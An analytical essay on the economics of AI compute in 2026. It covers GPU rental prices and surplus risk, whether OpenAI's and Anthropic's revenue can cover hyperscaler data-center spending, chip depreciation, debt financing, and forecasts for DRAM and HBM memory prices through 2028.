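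So far, lower token prices have not brought chip rents down. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A lab that paid those rents and charged those prices would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. How long labs can keep paying depends on their revenue.

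### How low can rents go?

Even in a surplus, an owner would keep a chip on as long as the rent covered its running costs, which are about 30 cents an hour for a chip in the modern rack.

The running costs of an H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, are also small. According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis uses 300 megawatts for more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networks. At 8 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip costs 11 to 14 cents an hour. An owner who rents space in someone else's building might pay another $150 a month per kilowatt, or 28 cents an hour per chip. With 10 cents for repairs and staff, the total is about 50 cents an hour. An owner who also owns the building would save only about half of that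 by switching the chip off.

In late November an H200 rented for about $6.50. That rent could fall by more than 90% before owners had a reason to switch the chips off. Owners might lose most of their investment long before then, but the chips would stay on the market. Low rents would therefore do little to shrink a surplus, which would last until demand grew or chips wore out.

Older chips would reach this floor first, because newer ones do more work per hour. If a new chip did three times as much work as an H200, and the new chip's rent fell to its full cost of $1.90 an hour, nobody would pay more than about 63 cents an hour for the H200. At that price, the H200's owner would be close to switching it off.

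Cheap old chips may still have plenty of uses. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep older GPUs useful for longer. Ornn, which publishes an index of GPU rental prices, found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

While power is scarce, owners may have a reason to remove an H200 much earlier. Based on SemiAnalysis' figures, a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large racks, needs about 2.1 kilowatts. The same power can run one and a half H200s, which would bring in about $7.60 an hour at $5 each. A GB300 brings in about $11 an hour, or just under $10 after subtracting roughly $1.10 an hour for the new rack. Replacing the H200s pays as long as rents are high and power is the limit. In a surplus, leaving the old chips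 in place would usually make more sense.

### GPU rents in 2026

Rents for AI chips rose for most of 2026. According to 中财网, Ornn's index for the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December. But by late November, rents for several chips had fallen from their peaks in October or early November.

| Chip | Rent on November 28, from EconoTimes | Change over the previous week | Fall from recent peak, from Ornn |
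|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | up 2.1% | no figure |
| H200 | $6.88 | up 14.7% | 16% |
| B200 | $9.52 | up 4.7% | about 9% |
| B300 | $10.85 | down 5.7% | 24% |

The figures differ partly because the publishers collect different prices and partly because they compare different dates. Ornn uses prices from completed rentals, while SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes combining prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contracts. EconoTimes reports that the average B200 rent outside the hyperscalers was 10.9% higher in November than in October. This is compatible with Ornn's decline, because a price that peaks in early November can fall for the rest of the month and still average more than it did in October.

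SemiAnalysis also found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

SpaceX, which has rented out a large amount of computing capacity to AI companies since it took over xAI's data centers, attracted the most attention. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reported that SemiAnalysis told its clients in late November that SpaceX had cut rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35% and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. 钛媒體's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reported that the rent for small clusters fell from $15–15.50 to $10–12 an hour, about what Anthropic and Google already paid for large ones. SpaceX is offering the H200s from early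 2027 for about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent at the time.

The H200s are a small part of what Anthropic rents from SpaceX. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion in June, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic is giving up old chips while its total commitment grows, so it does not appear to have too little work for its machines. However, the agreements allow either side to give 90 days' notice from January and March 2027, so they could end by early April and the end of May.

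### What does November's fall mean?

A surplus may be beginning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" that appeared within weeks. This overhang and the startups' attempts to pass their rented machines on to others are what one would expect after customers had ordered too much.

SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage of AI chips for rent is easing. For most of 2026, labs and hyperscalers took nearly all new chips on contracts of about five years, which left so few for shorter rentals that a handful of desperate customers set the price. Now Nvidia and its partners are opening over 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, which it plans to rent out for short periods. New US export rules have also forced owners to find new tenants for about 300 megawatts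 they had rented to foreign customers. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and bargain over the price.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that do not need fast networks, but rising sharply for large, well-connected ones (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). A week earlier, he said SpaceX's average GPU rental price was still rising (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker likewise says companies looking for 1,024 or more connected GPUs cannot find enough, even if they offer more than November's prices.

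The distinction makes technical sense, because thousands of chips can train one model together only if they exchange data quickly. SpaceX, for example, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic after delays in the connections to its other data centers and a mixture of incompatible chips caused problems, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. But Musk's company rents out chips and Baker invested early in Nvidia, so both men gain if people believe that chips are scarce. Musk's claim is also hard to check, because rents for the largest clusters are mostly private.

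SpaceX is cutting the price of chips for 2027 while looking for GB300s to rent now. It wants to run its Grok models on the rented chips and keep its own data center free for training. Musk has said that SpaceX is interested only in machines that are already running. SpaceX thus seems to find compute scarce today and to expect more competition for tenants next year.

For now, SemiAnalysis' explanation fits best. Small customers had been paying about $15 for chips that cost large ones $10–12, and most of that gap has closed. Even SpaceX's asking price of $5 for an H200 is well above the $2.85 that Introl thought an H100 owner needed. But the first months of a surplus would look much the same, with prices falling first for small, short rentals. Owners would have more reason to worry if rents on large clusters and long contracts also started to fall, or if chips stayed unrented after a price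 cut.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters expect supply to grow quickly in 2027 but disagree about 2028. In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 23.3 million in 2027. According to 快科技, SemiAnalysis expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips to fall by 28% in 2028, to $758 billion. Morgan Stanley expects the total capital spending of hyperscalers and neoclouds to keep growing that year, though more slowly.

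| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped (JPMorgan) | 10.1 million | 16.3 million | 23.3 million | no figure |
| Compute in gigawatts (Morgan Stanley) | about 30 | no figure | no figure | about 120 |
| Spending on AI chips (SemiAnalysis) | no figure | no figure | about $1.05 trillion, implied by the 28% fall | $758 billion |

The first two rows can be compared by power demand. If each new chip needs between 1.4 kilowatts, as at Colossus 1, and 2.1 kilowatts, as for a GB300, the 23.3 million chips of 2027 would need roughly 32 to 49 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley forecasts an average of 30 gigawatts of new data center capacity a year. The two banks may not count the same owners, and many chips are smaller than Nvidia's. But the comparison suggests that chips could arrive faster than data centers can take them, a risk that 中财网 also mentions. Unused chips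 would then pile up in 2027 while rents stayed high, so Nvidia would notice the problem before the companies collecting those rents.

If compute quadruples between 2025 and 2028, as in Morgan Stanley's figures, demand at unchanged rents has to grow by almost 60% a year to keep up. If it grows by 40% a year, it will reach only 2.7 times its 2025 level, and with an elasticity of 1, rents in 2028 would be about 30% lower than in 2025. If demand doubles every year, it will reach eight times its 2025 level and the shortage will get worse. The difference between demand growth that lowers rents and growth that worsens the shortage is well within the margin of error of any forecast of AI use.

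The stock of chips would keep growing in 2028 even if spending on them fell. Chips reaching the end of a six-year life that year would date from 2022, when the industry bought very few by comparison, so even $758 billion of new chips would add far more capacity than wore out. Part of the fall in spending could also come from lower prices, especially for memory. If SemiAnalysis is right, chipmakers' sales would fall in 2028 while the companies renting out chips were still looking for customers for the record deliveries of 2027.

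## Can AI revenue pay for the data centers?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $130 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers were spending almost six times as much on data centers that year. They can still recover the money, because a data center earns revenue for years after its owner has paid for it. The revenue they need each year depends largely on how long the chips last.

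### The break-even sum

Companies depreciate a machine by spreading its price over its useful life. If the four companies depreciate $750 billion of spending over five years, the expense is $150 billion a year. Over three years, it is $250 billion a year.

AI companies also have to pay for electricity, staff and sales. If these running costs take half of revenue and the rest pays for the data centers, customers would have to spend $300 billion a year for five years, or $500 billion a year for three, to cover the cost of what the four companies build in 2026.

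This assumes that a building wears out as fast as a chip. In the third quarter, Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networks and 35% into data centers, according to company remarks that Fitzgerald quotes. If that split holds for all four companies and the buildings last 20 years, the revenue they need falls by more than a quarter. But breaking even only gives investors their money back. If they also want 10% a year, as in the earlier rack example, the revenue has to be about a third higher over five years. The companies also plan to spend more in 2027, which will require additional revenue.

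| What revenue has to cover | Yearly revenue if chips last five years | Yearly revenue if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| The four companies' spending in 2026 | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| The same spending, with buildings lasting 20 years | about $220 billion | about $350 billion |
| The first row plus a 10% yearly return | about $400 billion | about $600 billion |
| Spending in 2026 and 2027, if 2027 reaches $1 trillion | $700 billion | about $1.2 trillion |

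The assumption that running costs take half is rough. A company that only rents out chips keeps much more than half of its revenue, because its running costs are small compared with the price of the chips. But its customers have their own costs. Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and paid $5.6 billion for compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). So a little under half of what Anthropic's customers paid went to data centers, whose owners still had to pay for electricity.

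Some of the $750 billion pays for Amazon's delivery business and for the ordinary storage and databases that cloud companies rent out, but the figure leaves out spending by Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds. Much of Meta's return appears as advertising revenue, because Meta uses AI to choose posts and advertisements. AI revenue can also replace revenue a company already had. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search business slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that investors fear AI is taking some of that business.

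### Cahn's $600 billion question

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made this kind of calculation famous. In September 2023 he estimated that the industry needed $200 billion in revenue to justify its chip purchases, and asked where that revenue was. In June 2024, Sequoia's follow-up, *AI's $600B Question*, tripled the estimate to $600 billion.

Cahn started with Nvidia's sales, which his result implies were heading for about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips were about half the cost of a data center, with the rest going to energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubled it again so that the companies buying the compute could earn a gross margin of 50%. He compared the resulting $600 billion with what he considered generous guesses of new AI revenue: $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six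 other companies. Even with a few more companies added, the total was about $500 billion short. OpenAI, which had most of the actual revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

Cahn's $600 billion is what customers have to pay over the whole life of one year's chips, because he did not divide by useful life. If companies buy the same amount every year, it is also what customers eventually have to pay each year. The $750 billion for 2026 already includes buildings, so updating his sum takes only his second doubling, which gives $1.5 trillion, or $300 billion a year for five years. People who say AI revenue is less than a tenth of what it should be may be using the same figures as people who say it is almost half.

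By Cahn's method, the revenue needed is now two and a half times what it was in 2024, while the leading labs' revenue has grown almost fortyfold. OpenAI's revenue was 0.6% of the amount needed in 2024, and the two leading labs together reach almost 9% in late 2026. Even so, the shortfall in dollars has more than doubled.

Cahn also expected the owners of AI chips to have little pricing power. Unlike a railway between two cities, a chip-hour is much the same whoever sells it, and new companies kept entering the market. He compared the business to airlines, which have high fixed costs and often compete fares down to the cost of carrying one more passenger. Chip rents did fall until October 2025, but the shortage of 2026 has given owners a great deal of pricing power, at least for now.

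### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then seems to have stopped. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article cited in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

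Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a short period extended to a full year. Companies calculate it in different ways. OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Actual third-quarter revenue, extended to a full year, comes to only $40 billion.

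Anthropic is growing faster. It reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that its annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth over the previous quarter fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when competitors' models had become relatively better, and thinks growth is likely to pick up again.

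The two labs differ even more in what they spend. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) also describes a company far from making a profit. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Excluding share-based pay and charges for an employee donation program, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

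Anthropic's margin shrank mainly because it rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The company says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). High chip rents thus help data center owners recover their investment at the labs' expense, but the labs' customers ultimately have to pay for both the labs and the data centers.

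Comparing late 2026 revenue with 2026 spending is a little unfair, because most of that revenue comes from chips that companies bought earlier. The four hyperscalers spent about $250 billion in 2024 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. Recovering that money over five years, with running costs at half of revenue, would take $260 billion of revenue a year. The two labs bring in half of that. Advertising, ordinary cloud services and other AI products could plausibly supply the rest.

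AI revenue must keep growing to pay for the data centers of 2026 and 2027. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew 23% between July and the end of October. If it kept growing 23% every three months and OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, their combined revenue would pass $300 billion in early 2028 and $700 billion in the spring of 2029. By then Anthropic alone would have annual revenue of about $650 billion, more than all of Google has now. That would be extraordinary, but Anthropic's ninefold growth in ten months was also extraordinary. If chips last only three years, those bought in 2026 would be nearly worn out by 2029.

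### Money from customers and money from suppliers

Cloud revenue also looks strong. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, Chittum reports. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. Even before this growth, in the third quarter of 2025, operating profit was about 35% of revenue at Amazon's cloud division and about 24% at Google's.

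Cloud revenue and lab revenue overlap. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $48 of it for compute, the two companies report $148 of revenue, though only $100 came from outside the AI industry. If Google then buys chips with the $48, the chipmaker reports revenue too. The break-even calculation should count only the bank's $100.

Suppliers can also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it arranged to sell another $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Several of these companies sell Anthropic compute or make the chips it uses. If Nvidia pays $1 billion for shares and Anthropic spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia records $1 billion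 of sales even though no new customer has paid for AI.

Such deals make demand look stronger than it is only if the customer could not have paid without them. Anthropic probably could have, since it had raised $141 billion from investors and held $131 billion in late October, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Its customers had therefore paid for most of its compute. About 250 of them each spent more than $10 million over twelve months, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, Rijo reports. Some of these customers are startups that pay partly with investors' money, so Anthropic's revenue doesn't come entirely from final users.

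OpenAI relies much more on investors. Forlini reports that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. That is probably more than it will receive from customers. It took in about $7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Much of its demand for compute would disappear if investors stopped paying for it, even if its customers stayed.

### Long contracts for compute, short ones for AI

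Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes. To keep compute at half of revenue, Anthropic needs about $141 billion of revenue in that year, roughly double its third-quarter pace.

According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), nearly half of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. That implies about $100 billion a year, so by the same rule Anthropic would need revenue averaging around $200 billion a year. The estimate is rough because Anthropic will buy some of the chips itself and pay for them before it uses them.

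About $214 billion of these promises are in agreements that it can end or that depend on conditions, but many others are binding. In its first filing, Anthropic listed $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, and Tully calculates that it would have to pay $441 billion of this whether or not it used the capacity. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promises, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time. Customers who increase their spending ninefold in a year could also cut it quickly if a rival offered a better or cheaper model.

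The cloud companies have made long commitments too. Google has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy, and has another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that have not started, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic has contracted to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose that revenue but still owe its suppliers. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future revenue. Much of the cloud companies' future revenue therefore depends on whether two labs keep growing.

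### How long does a chip earn money?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the hyperscalers write off their chips too slowly. In November 2025 he wrote on X that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, yet the companies buying them had begun writing them off over more years. He estimated this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice a common kind of fraud.

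Suppose a $3 million rack brings in $1.2 million a year after running costs. If its owner writes it off over six years, the annual charge is $500,000 and the reported profit is $700,000, while a three-year schedule raises the charge to $1 million and cuts the profit to $200,000. The cash is the same either way. But if the rack stops earning after three years, an owner using the six-year schedule will have reported $2.1 million of profit and must then write off the remaining $1.5 million, which reduces the total profit to $600,000.

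Google depreciated its servers over three years until 2020, then over four, and since 2023 over six. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the depreciation period for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. In the same month, Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers to five and a half years. The companies disclose these periods, so investors can recalculate profits using different ones. Burry's word "fraud" is therefore too strong, though he may still be right that profits are overstated.

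The amount at stake has grown since he wrote. If 65% of the $750 billion goes into servers and networks, writing it off over six years costs about $81 billion a year, and over three years about $163 billion a year. For the purchases of 2026 alone, the choice of schedule would change the four companies' combined yearly profit by about $80 billion.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. CoreWeave said its A100s were fully booked. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without earning enough to justify its price.

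Rents in 2026 are good for the companies. An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour at the end of November, slightly more than the $2.85 Introl thought an owner needed. An H100 bought in 2023 and written off over three years now has no book value but still earns a good income.

But the same chip rented for only $1.70 in October 2025, before new chips became so scarce. A chip's useful life thus depends on how many newer chips it competes with, and one year of scarcity cannot show how long chips will earn money when they are plentiful.

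The industry bought relatively few chips in 2022 and 2023, and demand grew enormously as they aged. Later chips may not have that advantage, because the much larger purchases of 2026 and 2027 will age together around 2030. Their owners also paid more for memory. A better test would be the rent of an H200 or B200 in a year when customers can get all the new chips they want. If that rent still covered running costs and a good part of the purchase price, a useful life of five or six years would be reasonable.

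### How lenders could end the boom

Companies pay to build a data center long before customers pay to use it, so building could stop for lack of money while customers were still waiting. The hyperscalers used to pay mainly with cash from their businesses. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. At Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter. If the four spend a trillion dollars in 2027, they will probably have to borrow more, sell shares or earn much more from their other businesses.

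The largest companies, such as Meta, which sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, were paying around 5% interest. CoreWeave, a neocloud, paid more than 9% on bonds it sold that year. The higher rate adds about 20 cents per chip-hour to the cost of a $4.5 million rack and its share of the site, repaid over five years. That hardly matters when rents are close to $10. A neocloud is in much more danger if lenders refuse to lend at all, or if it has to repay old debt when rents are low.

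Private credit funds, which lend money from insurers, pension funds and other investors without going through a bank, have paid for some of the construction. They often lend to a separate company set up to own one project. One such company owns the Louisiana data center that Meta will rent. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the company, and Meta owns the other 20%. The company borrowed money for the project by issuing bonds that run until 2049. Meta can end its lease after four years, but it has guaranteed part of the site's value for a time. This arrangement keeps most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet, although Meta could end up paying some of it.

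Such arrangements make it hard to know how much the industry owes. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The total includes orders for equipment not yet delivered, so not all of it is debt, but the bank warns that these obligations can have effects similar to debt.

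Chipmakers also help their customers borrow. One company bought Google's AI chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes what appears to be the same deal, in which Broadcom supports the value of the chips for the lenders who are repaid first. If a surplus made the chips lose their value, Broadcom could have to pay those lenders just as its own sales were falling. Telecommunications suppliers such as Lucent got into similar trouble around 2000, after lending customers money to buy their equipment.

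Investors are treating Anthropic and OpenAI very differently. On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors bought 980 million at $83 before trading began on November 19. Anthropic itself received about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover more than a year of its compute commitments. OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering its valuation and the amount it wanted, Forlini reports. A source told her that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the rate it expects to use cash in 2026.

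On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's fell 8%. A Senate hearing on Nvidia the day before may explain part of these declines. But CoreWeave's fall also shows how one lab's disappointing revenue could reduce chip orders. A company that rents out compute would find it harder to raise money, so it would order fewer chips even if its existing ones were fully in use.

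### Zitron, Kedrosky and Thompson

Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, has argued for years that generative AI is a bad business. He says that labs sell their products for less than they cost to provide, that too few people would pay the full price, and that investors cover the difference while suppliers count the money as demand. This still describes OpenAI's results quite well but not Anthropic's, because customers have paid for most of Anthropic's compute and its revenue has grown while it cut prices. Zitron's argument that the demand comes from only a few companies is stronger. If OpenAI had to cut its spending sharply, other customers would need to take over a huge amount of capacity.

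Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries more about the loans. Companies are borrowing for decades to build data centers whose most expensive equipment lasts only a few years, so they will have to buy new chips several times before they repay the debt. He also points out that the boom mixes technology with real estate and easy credit, which have each played a part in earlier bubbles. His argument can hold even if AI is useful and popular, because it depends only on lenders losing confidence before the borrowers have earned enough.

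In October 2025, the journalist Derek Thompson published an interview with Kedrosky titled *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop*. AI revenue in 2026 has since made him less skeptical, with good reason. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $9 billion and was spending more on compute than it received from customers. By the second quarter of 2026, it was receiving more than $2 for every dollar it spent on compute. Critics who said nobody would pay enough for AI were wrong about at least one large company.

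Kedrosky's argument is harder to rebut with one year of revenue. Banks and funds made many of their loans when chips were scarce, rents were rising and borrowers could easily find tenants. If rents fell, neoclouds would have less money to pay interest, and lenders would have less reason to renew the loans.

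## Will the memory shortage end in a glut?

Memory makers are also adding capacity when nobody knows how much their customers will spend in the future, and they have overbuilt before. Most outside forecasters expect memory prices to start falling in 2028, while the makers expect the shortage to last at least until then. Falling prices would not necessarily mean a surplus, because in 2026 memory sells for several times what it costs to make.

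### Why memory moves in cycles

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM. Ordinary DRAM follows common standards, so a PC maker can swap one company's chips for another's and usually buys the cheapest. A new factory costs more than $10 billion and takes two or three years to build. By then the chipmaker has already spent most of what each chip will cost, so it often loses less by selling below full cost than by stopping production.

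Even three companies can overbuild. All three see the same high prices during a shortage, and one that held back would lose customers to the other two. They therefore tend to expand together, and their new factories open at about the same time.

The last full cycle began during the pandemic, when people bought PCs to work and study at home. In the summer of 2021, large buyers paid $4.10 under contract for a standard 8-gigabit chip, which holds one gigabyte. Sales of PCs and phones fell in 2022, and device makers used up the memory in their warehouses before ordering more. By September 2023 the chip's contract price had fallen 68% to $1.30. Micron's revenue halved from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, and the company went from a profit of $8.7 billion to a loss of $5.8 billion. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023.

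Memory makers ended the slump by running factories below capacity and delaying new ones. SK hynix cut its capital spending by more than half. These cuts left the industry with less capacity in 2025, when cloud companies suddenly wanted more memory.

### How AI caused the shortage

Micron has told investors since 2024 that HBM takes about three times as many silicon wafers as the same capacity of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM. It expects the ratio to rise with later generations of HBM. The chips in an HBM stack need space for thousands of extra connections, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

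Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of ordinary DRAM. If their owners move 30% of the wafers to HBM, the factories will make 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. That leaves 30% less memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

The makers had a good reason to switch to HBM. TrendForce (2025) found that in the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, the generation then in use, cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. Since HBM needs three times as many wafers to store the same amount of data, each wafer of HBM brought in at least a third more revenue.

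Buyers still had more bargaining power than memory makers that spring. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 purchases in May 2025 and got HBM3e at a much lower price than it had paid for its 2025 supply, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. In the third quarter, cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and also began stocking up on ordinary server memory. Memory makers had already moved wafers to HBM, and prices jumped.

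TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about 270% in 2026, a sixfold increase in 18 months. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that average DRAM prices in early 2026 exceeded the highest scenario analysts had modeled.

Ordinary memory became so expensive that a wafer of server DDR5 earned more than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce research covered in Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Makers now had a reason to shift wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory, so they could demand higher prices from HBM buyers. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise by 70–140% in 2027.

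That may still not be enough to make HBM more profitable than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM4, the next generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. The broker GF Securities assumes $16 per gigabyte for ordinary DRAM that year. Because HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte, it would need to sell for $48 per gigabyte to bring in as much per wafer. Makers may therefore move some wafers back to ordinary DRAM, which would help buyers of PCs and phones before any new factory opens.

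### Price forecasts

TrendForce expects quarterly price rises for ordinary DRAM to shrink during 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecast rises of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these would still leave ordinary DRAM 8–31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the start.

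A week later TrendForce became more cautious. In its new base case, contract prices may be flat in the second half of 2027 and will fall for all types of DRAM from the first quarter of 2028, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. In its pessimistic case, server makers cut their orders and use up their stocks, and prices fall from the last quarter of 2027. TrendForce says suppliers are reviewing their plans for three reasons: US politics could slow data center construction, Nvidia could change how it helps neoclouds borrow, and new US export rules restrict AI chips and rented compute in Asia.

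GF Securities expects DRAM contract prices to rise about 9% during 2027, down from an earlier forecast of 27%. In its base case, prices then fall 50% in 2028, from $16 per gigabyte to $8. They fall 25%, to $12, if demand is strong and 75%, to $4, if it is weak, according to 金融界's *广发证券（香港）下调2027年DRAM合约价格涨幅预期* (2026).

Kang Kyung-soo of the research firm Counterpoint expects a milder fall of 20–30% in 2028. 황 (2026) reports in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어* that Kang does not consider this a glut. He expects memory makers to shift some supply from servers back to phones, cars and other products, so that prices return to normal. He also thinks cloud companies are running out of money to spend. Their capital spending has risen from less than half of their operating cash flow to over 80%, and to 96% at Microsoft. Kang thinks growth in cloud companies' capital spending could slow to almost zero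 in 2028.

The trade publication DIGITIMES has covered predictions of both an earlier and a later downturn. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fear that the building boom will lead to oversupply. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow in 2027 but the market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

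The memory makers disagree with nearly all of this. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, with "greater tightness in the industry" than in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to 第一财经's *美光科技高管，释放存储短缺强信号* (2026).

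| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, base case | Smaller rises, then flat | Prices fall from the first quarter of 2028 |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | Prices fall from the fourth quarter | Steeper falls in 2028 |
| GF Securities | Prices rise about 9% during the year | Fall of 50% in 2028, with a range of 25–75% |
| Counterpoint | Prices roughly stable | Fall of 20–30% in 2028 |
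| Sigmaintell | Shortage eases | Market grows in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Micron | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 |
| SK hynix | Shortage | Shortage until 2030 |

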